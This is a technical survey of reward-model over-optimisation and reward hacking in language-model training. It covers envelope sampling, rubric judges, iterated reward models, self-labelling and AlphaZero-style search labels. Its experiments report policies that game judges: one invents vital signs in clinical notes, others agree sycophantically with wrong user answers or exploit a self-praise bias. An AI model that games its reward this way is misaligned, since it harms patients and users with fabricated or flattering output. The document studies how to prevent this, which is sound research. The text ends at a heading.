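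Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge's score, and η the optimisation pressure, which is 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. The ideal policy for r is proportional to π₀e^(ηr), where π₀ is the starting policy. The regret is the amount by which this policy falls short of the one that the developer would get by optimising h directly, counting average true reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that

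regret ≤ (η/2) · C · Var(h − r).

The variance measures how much the judge's remaining error varies across the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability after optimisation to its probability of being drawn for labelling. This maximum is over all outputs and over the policies optimised for r, for h and for every mixture of the two.

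The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals 1/η times the KL divergence of the policy for r from the policy for h. This can be written as η times the integral of (1 − t)V(t) from t = 0 to 1, where V(t) is the variance of h − r under the policy optimised for the reward r + t(h − r). No output is more than C times as likely under any of these policies as under the labelling distribution, so V(t) is at most C · Var(h − r). The integral of 1 − t is one half, so the regret is at most (ηC/2) · Var(h − r).

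In the earlier example with rare overrated outputs, 0.1% of plain samples were bad, but the optimised policy produced bad outputs 89% of the time. The coverage factor of plain samples is therefore at least 890, and an error that looks negligible on plain samples can dominate after optimisation. If experts label only optimised samples, they miss good outputs that the judge underrates, because optimisation moves the policy away from them.

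### Envelope sampling

A developer can't calculate C without knowing the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward function that might be the true one and the policy each would produce. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. These maximum probabilities form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a distribution for choosing which outputs to label.

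Suppose there are three outputs and two possible policies. The first policy produces the outputs with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The outputs' maximum probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to Z = 1.7, so the envelope samples the outputs 47%, 47% and 6% of the time. Its worst-case coverage factor is 1.7. Sampling the three outputs equally would give 2.4, and sampling from the first policy would give 8.

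No labelling distribution has a worst-case factor below Z. The factor is the largest ratio of maximum probability to labelling probability, so it is at least as large as the average of those ratios. Weighted by the labelling probabilities, that average is Z. Under the envelope every ratio equals Z, so the envelope achieves the lowest possible worst-case factor. Yuri Shtarkov published this theorem in 1987 in work on data compression.

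The method still needs a set of possible true rewards. The researchers assume that the judge is nearly right, in the sense that its error varies by at most S between any two outputs and has a standard deviation of at most M across optimised samples. They concede that a developer typically can't verify this. If M is at least half of S, an output with probability s under the optimised policy gets an envelope value of

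s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−ηS)).

Suppose ηS = 3 and the optimised policy gives one output a probability of 90% and ten others 1% each. The envelope lowers the first probability to 37% and raises each of the others to 6.3%.

To sample from the envelope, the developer uses rejection sampling, drawing outputs from the optimised policy and keeping each one with probability 1/(1 − s + s·e^(ηS)). The developer keeps an output with a probability of e^(−ηS) about half the time, and almost always keeps much rarer ones. For long texts the same formula applies whatever M is, because any exact wording is so improbable. In practice the procedure discards some of the most predictable texts, and it probably favours long ones, since every extra word makes a text less probable.

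### Label counts in a simple model

The researchers worked out how many labels each source needs in a model with one good output and K bad ones. The judge overrates all the bad outputs equally. The starting policy produces a bad output with a small total probability ε, split evenly or almost evenly among the K. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the output that was labelled, so the experts need to see nearly every bad output.

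Labelling each of K bad outputs at least once is like collecting a full set of K cards from random packets, which takes about K log K packets. Only a fraction ε of plain samples are bad, so plain sampling takes about (K/ε) log K labels. With K = 100 and ε = 1%, that is roughly 46,000 labels, compared with 460 if every sample were bad. Under enough optimisation pressure, the envelope gives every bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), so it needs on the order of K log K labels. No distribution of independent draws can improve on that order.

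About K log K labels are also enough for samples drawn from the optimised policy without reweighting, because the same proof shows that this policy gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2K). The result therefore does not show that the reweighting is necessary. The counts also assume that experts' labels don't generalise. A reward model or a rewritten rubric can apply one correction to many similar outputs, so a few labels may be enough in practice.

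### Clinical notes

In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, gave each note up to two points for each of nine elements, including vital signs such as blood pressure and pulse. It checked whether the note documented these elements, not whether the details were true. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The optimised policy's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

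OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rated eight notes in place of the physicians, and another OpenAI model used those ratings to rewrite the judge's rubric. The researchers then trained the starting policy against the new rubric with DPO. They repeated the procedure three times and tested the results on 16 new conversations.

| Training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, plain labels | The same, envelope labels | Quality, plain labels | Quality, envelope labels |
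|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra rated the notes' quality from 0 to 1. After 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels prevented harm but did not measurably improve the notes, since the increase from the starting 0.651 to 0.658 is well within the noise.

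The rewritten rubrics from one of the three repetitions suggest a reason for the difference. Both included a warning against inventing vital signs. But under the rubric based on plain samples, a note with an unsupported claim could still earn one of the two points for vital signs, while a note with no vital signs earned none, so inventing them could raise a note's score. The rubric based on envelope samples gave no points for an invented set of vital signs.

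The size of the effect is uncertain. In that repetition, after 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs when training used plain labels, and none did when it used envelope labels. When the researchers reran the training twice with the same two rubrics and different random seeds, the gap was much smaller, with 15 of 128 such notes for plain labels and 10 of 128 for envelope labels. One repetition also supplied 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% figure.

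An earlier run with older models showed the same pattern, with 1,600 notes per condition but only one repetition. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. Plain labels lowered it only to 17.4%, while envelope labels lowered it to 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the reference and the rubric editor, so the result does not depend on OpenAI's models. Even with envelope labels, however, the reference found some substantive fabrication in 65% of notes, compared with 72% before training.

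In both versions, the model that supplied the labels also graded the final notes. Liu and colleagues found that policies can learn to fool strong LLM judges, and physicians might have rated these notes differently. Counting invented blood pressures is easier than rating quality, so the fabrication figures are probably more reliable. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which sells software for writing clinical notes, and two of them did the work as interns there.

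### Sycophancy

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. They didn't train any weights, because with two possible answers they could compute the ideal optimised policy exactly.

The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 expert labels reduced the error rate to 33.5% when the experts labelled plain samples, and to 2.1% when they labelled envelope samples. Plain samples were correct 97% of the time, so the experts rarely saw the wrong answers that the judge overrated, whereas about half of the envelope samples were wrong.

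These figures count repeated labels. The 58 questions had only 116 answers in total, and a developer would not normally pay for the same label twice. With 58 different labels, the error was 36.9% for plain samples and 19.4% for envelope samples, so envelope sampling still has an advantage, but a smaller one. With all 116 labels, the error was 0.06% whatever the source. Collecting all 116 took about 450 draws with envelope sampling, compared with more than 14,000 with plain sampling.

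As in the simple model, each label corrected only one answer. The experiment therefore confirms how often each source finds the judge's errors but does not test how well a corrected judge generalises to new questions.

### Optimised samples without the reweighting

The appendices compare all three sources. The clinical results in this table are for 64 updates, and regret in the simulation was about 4.0 without any labels.

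| | Plain samples | Optimised samples | Envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs | 29 of 192 | 1 of 192 | 4 of 192 |
| Clinical quality | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Unsupported claims per clinical note | 6.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Wrong trivia answers after 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Regret in simulation after 64 labels | about 4.0 | above 3.4 | below 0.2 |

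On clinical notes, optimised samples did at least as well as envelope samples, and chance would not easily explain the difference in unsupported claims. The researchers had set the rejection sampler to keep about 80% of its candidates, so the two methods had little room to differ, and 17 of the 24 labelled notes were the same. Most of the benefit on these notes therefore came from labelling what the optimised policy wrote, not from envelope theory.

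The simulation was designed to make the reweighting matter. It had four bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1, which the judge scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At η = 2, each extra point of score multiplies an output's weight by e², or about 7.4, so the optimised policy produces the most overrated output 99.7% of the time. When experts label samples from this policy, they correct the judge's score for that output but rarely see the others. The next round of optimisation then moves about 96% of the probability to the output with a score of 5, so the policy is nearly as bad as before.

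An equal mix of optimised and plain samples didn't help, because the other three bad outputs were rare in both sources. Envelope samples included all four. A developer could also find the faults one at a time, by retraining the judge and collecting new labels after each correction.

In this simulation, the researchers used the true rewards to set S and M and sampled from the envelope directly, neither of which a developer could do. Rejection sampling would have needed about 13 million candidates for each one it kept. The researchers propose training a policy with a bonus for rare outputs, which would take less computation, but they have shown this working only where they could list every output.

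The envelope also can't distinguish harmful rare outputs from harmless ones before the experts label them. Adding 12 good outputs to the original 5 meant it needed about four times as many labels to remove most of the regret, and a language model has vastly more harmless rare outputs than that. For now, the evidence is considerably better for labelling optimised samples than for reweighting them.

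Some developers generate labels without experts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that one reward model scores highly but for which a pair of models shows high uncertainty. The researchers assume that such answers are bad, pair each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and add around 1,000 pairs to the training data. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. The labels cost little, but they are wrong when an unusual answer deserves its high score. The search can also miss errors that both models share.

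### Excellent outputs from other models

Developers can also label outputs that are better than anything the starting policy usually writes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model mainly needs to be accurate among the best outputs. They express true quality and proxy score as percentiles, and the optimised policy weights an output with proxy percentile v by e^(ηv). The KL divergence then depends only on η, not on which outputs the proxy misranks.

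At η = 20, or about 2 nats, a perfect proxy yields outputs at the 95th percentile of true quality on average. A proxy that reverses the order within the worst 90% of outputs still reaches the 84th percentile. One that reverses the order within the best half reaches only the 55th, even though it ranks the bottom half correctly.

However, the weight in this calculation depends on the proxy's score, not on true quality, so the outputs that the proxy ranks highly need to deserve their rank. A judge could order excellent clinical notes perfectly and still fail if it also gave full marks to notes with invented vital signs. Labels on excellent outputs help a proxy choose among good answers, but they may not expose bad answers that it overrates.

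Zhang and colleagues used stronger models to get excellent outputs. They asked GPT-4.1 to write a rubric for each question, then showed it two answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. In the repeated version, they scored a pool of answers with the current rubric and used the two highest-scoring ones for the next revision. This method uses search to choose what to label, although the label is a written criterion and the candidates come from other models. On one medical question, two answers tied at 18 points out of 20 until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

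The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each rubric. They also trained it against ordinary reward models based on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers. The table gives the results on health questions. The win rate is against a stronger version of the policy, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
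| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

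Replacing the policy's own answers with better ones gave worse results with the ordinary reward model. Adding the better answers to the existing data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which suggests that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 favoured. Better answers helped the rubrics more, perhaps because a written criterion can describe what makes an answer good regardless of the style of the model that wrote the answer.

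In longer training runs, policies trained against the basic rubrics soon peaked and then declined quickly. Revising the rubrics several times on varied answers made the decline come much later but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates are biased in the rubrics' favour. The improvement on HealthBench is stronger evidence because its criteria come from physicians. The revised rubrics were still weak at telling good answers apart. On pairs of answers from the stronger model, the basic rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 40% of the time and the best revised rubric 49%, with ties counted as disagreements.

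### How policies exploit rubrics

Experts can sometimes find a judge's faults without specially chosen outputs. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria on medical answers from the untrained policy, and 19.8% on science answers. Labelling a modest number of plain samples would have revealed mistakes this common.

Across their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted content that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it. These proportions barely changed during training, even as the number of mistakes grew. They were also nearly the same for the strong judge, which made about a seventh as many mistakes.

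Correcting such mistakes does not help when the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, models that judged without the rubric still preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of questions. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. An expert who only checks the criteria would approve the trained policy's answers. Whichever outputs the developer selects, an expert has to rate each answer as a whole to find its faults.

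Some remedies need no expert labels during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. With criteria removed, it still fell 18.0 or 16.4 points.

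Which labels can reveal a fault also depends on when the policy discovers it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge known biases. In each run, the policy earned a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a set format or praise for its own answer. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

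The policy began exploiting a bonus earlier when the feature it rewarded had tended to accompany good answers at the start of training, because ordinary learning then made that feature more common. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Labels on samples from a policy optimised for only 200 steps would probably have revealed the first bias but not the second.

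Of the three biases the policy exploited on health questions, the one it began to exploit last lowered its score the most. This was the self-praise bonus, which it began to exploit at step 460. The policy ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The other two biases left the score at 43.2 and 44.4.

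## Retraining the reward model in rounds

A policy can begin exploiting a fault in the reward model hundreds of training steps after the experts have finished labelling. Developers therefore often repeat the cycle. They optimise the policy against the current reward model, collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. If the policy has learned to produce an overrated output, the experts will probably see it in the next round and mark it down. Further rounds are less likely to correct the scores of good outputs that the reward model underrates, because the policy rarely writes them.

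### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how much rounds should help. A single run that moves the policy a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gains d(α − β log d) in true reward. Suppose a developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Every round then gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

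and the k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Covering a distance d in k equal rounds would gain β·d·log k more than covering it in a single run. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, a single run peaks at 16 nats with a gain of 1.01. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.72, and in four rounds 2.42. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

The derivation assumes that distances add up, so that k rounds of d/k end at distance d from the original policy. Gao and colleagues had some evidence for this, because d grew fairly steadily with the number of steps in their runs. Their assumption that α and β stay the same in every round is more doubtful. Later reward models may be better because they learn from more labels, or worse because the policy's outputs have become harder to judge.

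Retraining the reward model in rounds reduces the loss captured by β but not the loss captured by α, which comes from selecting outputs for the reward model's noise. Each new reward model has new noise, and training the policy against it selects for that noise instead. The α terms of the k rounds add up to αd for any k.

The prediction must fail for large k, since log k has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down once each round became too short, but they didn't know where. The unlimited growth comes from the formula's unrealistic steepness near d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) limits the total gain to at most αd, however many rounds the developer runs.

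### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from these labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The researchers ran most variants eight times, and varied three choices:

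- Labels: use only the newest, pool all the labels so far, or draw a sample of fixed size from all rounds.
- Reward: use only the newest reward model, average the scores of all the models so far, take the lowest of their scores, or average their weights.
- Starting policy: go back to the original policy, continue from the latest one, or blend the weights from the start and end of the previous round.

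Pooling the labels and restarting from the original policy gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three ways of combining labels, as long as the policy had restarted from the original.

Some of this advantage comes from the number of labels, because by the fourth round a pooled dataset was four times the size of the first. But a reward model trained only on the newest labels also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more labels than the first model. The main difference was that its labels were for answers written by an optimised policy. This supports labelling optimised outputs, although producing that policy required the labels from three earlier rounds.

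Combining reward models made little difference when they had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest performed almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. When Wolf and colleagues combined this with sampled labels, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round had a new reward model. The policy's answers had become less varied, which left training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

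The experiment tests the β·d·log k prediction only imperfectly. The prediction assumes that the policy continues from round to round in short steps, but these policies trained well past their peak in each round. In the best variant, the policy covered the whole distance again in each round, so the improvement came from better reward models. The prediction excludes this kind of improvement because it assumes that α and β stay constant.

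Gains shrank with the number of rounds, as the prediction implies. According to the formula, the second round adds 0.69 times βd, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues found that improvement levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and that a little over-optimisation remained after four in every variant. Average scores showed only part of the problem. When the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the gap between them widened again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

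### Scarce expert supervision

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how few expert judgements a developer needs when collecting them in rounds. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, replaced human experts. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it out of 100. The proxy was the same kind of model as the policy, instructed to grade in the same way.

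Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but took up to about 100,000 expert gradings. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved, with the reduction in expert gradings in brackets.

| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
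| Proxy with rubrics rewritten in rounds | up to 35% (50 times fewer) | about 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Proxy fine-tuned in rounds, smallest budget | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Proxy fine-tuned in rounds, largest budget | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

With rubrics, the expert model graded 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. If the average score it gave had dropped by more than one standard deviation, the researchers stopped training and sampled new outputs from the current policy. The expert then graded these and wrote new rubrics based on ten of the gradings. Most of the expert's work went into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between rubrics, and later rounds added little. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy's original instructions.

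The researchers fine-tuned the proxy on a fixed schedule to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique. With the smallest budget, they first trained it on 3,000 expert gradings of the original policy's outputs. They then trained it on 1,500 gradings of the latest policy's outputs after every 500 steps for stories, or every 250 for research plans.

For stories, they also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many gradings as the largest fine-tuning budget allowed. In every round, the policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps. Each update sharply improved the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current outputs, but the agreement disappeared after a few hundred steps.

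A score of 62 does not show whether the expert disliked the plot or the prose, so a proxy can match it using features that stop predicting the expert's scores when the policy changes. A critique gives reasons that may also apply to later outputs. In another test, the researchers gave the proxy the critiques without the scores, and the policy recovered about 80% of the improvement, as much as with the same amount of data from full responses. However, the proxy trained only on scores also produced its number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which may explain some of their robustness.

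Ye and Benton also tested each round's proxy by restarting training from the original policy. Training against the second- or third-round proxy recovered the full improvement, but training against the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the original policy's outputs, did not. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the original policy, but after several hundred steps of optimisation, the later two agreed with the expert more closely than the first did. The later two were also trained on more gradings, but if quantity alone explained the difference, they should have agreed more closely near the original policy too.

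The researchers ran each method only once or twice. The same expert supplied the labels and measured the results, so a policy that learned to exploit the expert's faults would appear to have improved.

### When outside labels are not enough

Retraining in rounds with an outside judge may not settle on a good reward model, or on any stable one. Wolf and colleagues compare the process to performative prediction, the study of models that influence the data they later learn from. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining soon settles on a single stable model. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, but reinforcement learning generally does not meet this condition.

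In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can even strengthen the errors that the policy exploits. In one of their simulations, each output was a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small network trained on the true rewards of the 50 most recent outputs. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, although every label was correct.

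This failure was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network could make standard retraining work much better. As a small network is fitted to the latest outputs, it may become less accurate on others, and the policy then moves towards outputs that are now scored too highly. This could also help explain why pooling old and new labels worked so well for Wolf and colleagues.

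If a reward model can't be accurate everywhere, it may help to focus it on what the policy currently writes, even without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model in stages on the original comparisons, with more weight on those that better represent the current policy's outputs. The resulting policy reached a higher final reward than one trained in the standard way. The method adds no information about outputs unlike any in the original data, so it can't replace new judgements once the policy has moved far enough from that data.

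Gauthier and colleagues instead change how the policy is optimised. Their correction lowers the reward for outputs that the reward model scores too highly, particularly those whose scores would change most if the reward model were trained on them. Calculating the correction exactly requires the true reward, so in practice they compare the last two versions of the reward model and treat a drop in an output's score as a sign that it was too high.

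The researchers tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they repeatedly trained to imitate the best of eight answers. They took preference labels from a second model and retrained only the last layer of the reward model. A third model compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions. The version with access to the true preferences beat standard retraining 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The larger win is partly to be expected, because that version used the true preferences to choose answers as well as to train the reward model. The comparison also doesn't show that standard retraining made the language model worse than it was at the start.

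### Pairs that the reward model labels itself

In all these experiments, new labels came from a judge outside the loop. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, removed the judge and let a preference model label the policy's outputs. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a base model on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.
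2. For each new prompt, sample 64 answers from the policy.
3. Use the base model to run a knockout tournament among the answers and find the best and the worst.
4. Record the best answer as preferred to the worst. As an option, discard pairs about which the base model is less confident, or whose answers the policy was unlikely to write.
5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human and self-labelled pairs.

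The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is the rate of agreement with held-out human comparisons. The win rate is how often the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a single sample from the starting policy. A separate model trained on the held-out comparisons determined the winner.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
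| Human comparisons and self-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Human comparisons and best-against-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Human comparisons and best-against-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The gain from the best-against-worst pairs was similar to or larger than the gain from doubling the number of human comparisons. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the human comparisons often involved answers that the policy would rarely write, while the self-labelled answers came from the policy itself. Part of the gain came from how the base model labelled the pairs. It compared two answers side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one separately, and its accuracy was already 72.5%. The new reward model, which had to score answers separately, only matched the base model's accuracy.

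### Errors that self-labelling corrects or reinforces

Pace and colleagues prove that the labels are reliable if the base model's errors are always small. Suppose its predicted preference probability is within ε of the true one for every possible pair, and that people would always agree on some pairs. For those pairs, the base model gives the preferred answer a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the selected pair has the highest predicted probability of any pair, so its prediction is also at least 1 − ε. The true probability that people prefer the selected "best" answer is therefore at least 1 − 2ε.

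The condition must hold for every pair, including pairs with extreme outputs, and over-optimisation happens when a reward model is badly wrong about a few of those. In the earlier example with noisy scores and one badly overrated output in every 1,000, the base model would be almost certain that an overrated output was better than an ordinary one. The true probability would be close to zero, so ε would be nearly 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

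In the same example, noise causes the base model to mislabel 25% of random pairs of ordinary outputs. When it compares only the best and worst of 64, noise reverses only about 0.1% of the labels, because the gap in quality is usually large. But the chance of drawing at least one bad output rises from 0.2% with a random pair to 6% with 64 samples. The base model then ranks the bad output as the best answer, and the new reward model learns to prefer it.

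Self-labelling can correct inconsistent errors, such as those caused by too few human comparisons, because a wide gap in score between the best and worst answers usually reflects a real difference in quality. If the base model makes an error consistently, self-labelling can only reinforce it, though an outside judge who saw the same pair could reverse the label.

Pace and colleagues recognised that selecting with a large N could exploit the base model's errors, but saw no sign of this up to N = 64. That is fairly light optimisation, as best-of-64 moves the output distribution by only 3.2 nats. They also repeated the procedure after reinforcement learning, drawing new samples from the optimised policy and using the latest reward model as the base. This reduced the gains in accuracy on human comparisons but improved the summaries that the reward model picked. The result is encouraging, but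 human comparisons still made up half of the training data.

### Self-made labels under heavier training

Later experiments with self-made labels trained policies for longer, mostly on reasoning problems instead of human preferences. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested majority voting, in which the most common of a model's own answers to a problem counts as correct. The reward rose quickly and soon peaked, while label accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero. Under this rule, a policy can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. The paper's own method, which updates a reference model during training, steadily improved label accuracy. Without those updates, accuracy stayed at around 25%.

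Self-generated data can also reduce exploitation. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a policy learned to exploit a fixed reward model. Retraining the reward model alongside the policy substantially reduced the exploitation, whether the data was real or self-generated. A reward model may benefit from training on the policy's new outputs if it still judges most of them correctly, whereas in the majority-voting runs the labels soon became mostly wrong.

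*ConsistRM* (2026) tries to make the labels a reward model generates for itself more reliable by combining the model's current judgement with the average of its judgements from earlier rounds. This should reduce errors that vary from round to round, but errors the model makes in every round will remain.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main cause of training collapse, and tests replacing a limited number of them with true answers. The researchers' own method for choosing which labels to replace worked well, but training still collapsed with the other methods they tried. Their method chooses the labels whose correction would most change what the policy learns from its answers. The policy still improved strongly when the researchers discarded all the remaining self-made labels and trained it only on the true answers.

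## Game-playing programs trained on search results

Training on self-made labels has worked far better in board games than in the language-model experiments above. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Because its labels came from search, it is the strongest evidence that search can produce better labels than plain sampling.

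### Expert iteration

Two groups developed the method independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The apprentice is a neural network that gives each move a probability without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search, which tries out many continuations before it chooses a move. Each round has four steps:

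1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supply a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the results of those searches.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

In the Hex experiments, the researchers first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. After training on 400,000 labelled positions, the network, without looking ahead, won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the network then guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Guidance made the search about twice as slow, but doubling the plain search's simulations instead would have won only 56% of games.

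The form of the label also affected playing strength. A network can learn to predict only the move that the search chose, or the share of simulations that went through each move. Both kinds of network predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network learns which mistakes are serious.

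### How AlphaZero makes its labels

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's version of the method. One network takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi.

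The search consists of many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation takes the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the earlier simulations that took this move, or zero if there were none. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) counts the visits to it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes this estimate in the averages for all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the program uses the true result instead.

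Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, and c = 1. Move A looks good at first, with a value of 0.4, but the opponent has a strong reply, so every later simulation through A returns −0.6. Every simulation through B returns 0.1. The formula gives both moves a score of zero at the start, and the first simulation takes A, the more probable move.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Average value of A | Average value of B |
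|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.10 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 11 | 89 | −0.51 | 0.10 |

The search has overturned the network's first choice, and the visit shares of 11% and 89% become the label for the policy. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and played both sides of each game this way. At the end, the rules of Go determined the result z, which became the value label for every position in the game (1 if the player to move there had won, −1 if not). Training then lowered

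loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights,

where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the network's probability for it. In the example, the middle term is 1.11 before training and would fall to 0.35 if the network matched the search exactly.

Search affects the training labels in two ways. The network learns to imitate the share of search visits each move received, and these shares depend largely on the network's own value estimates. The value label is the result of a finished game, which search affects only by choosing the moves.

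### Playing strength in 2017

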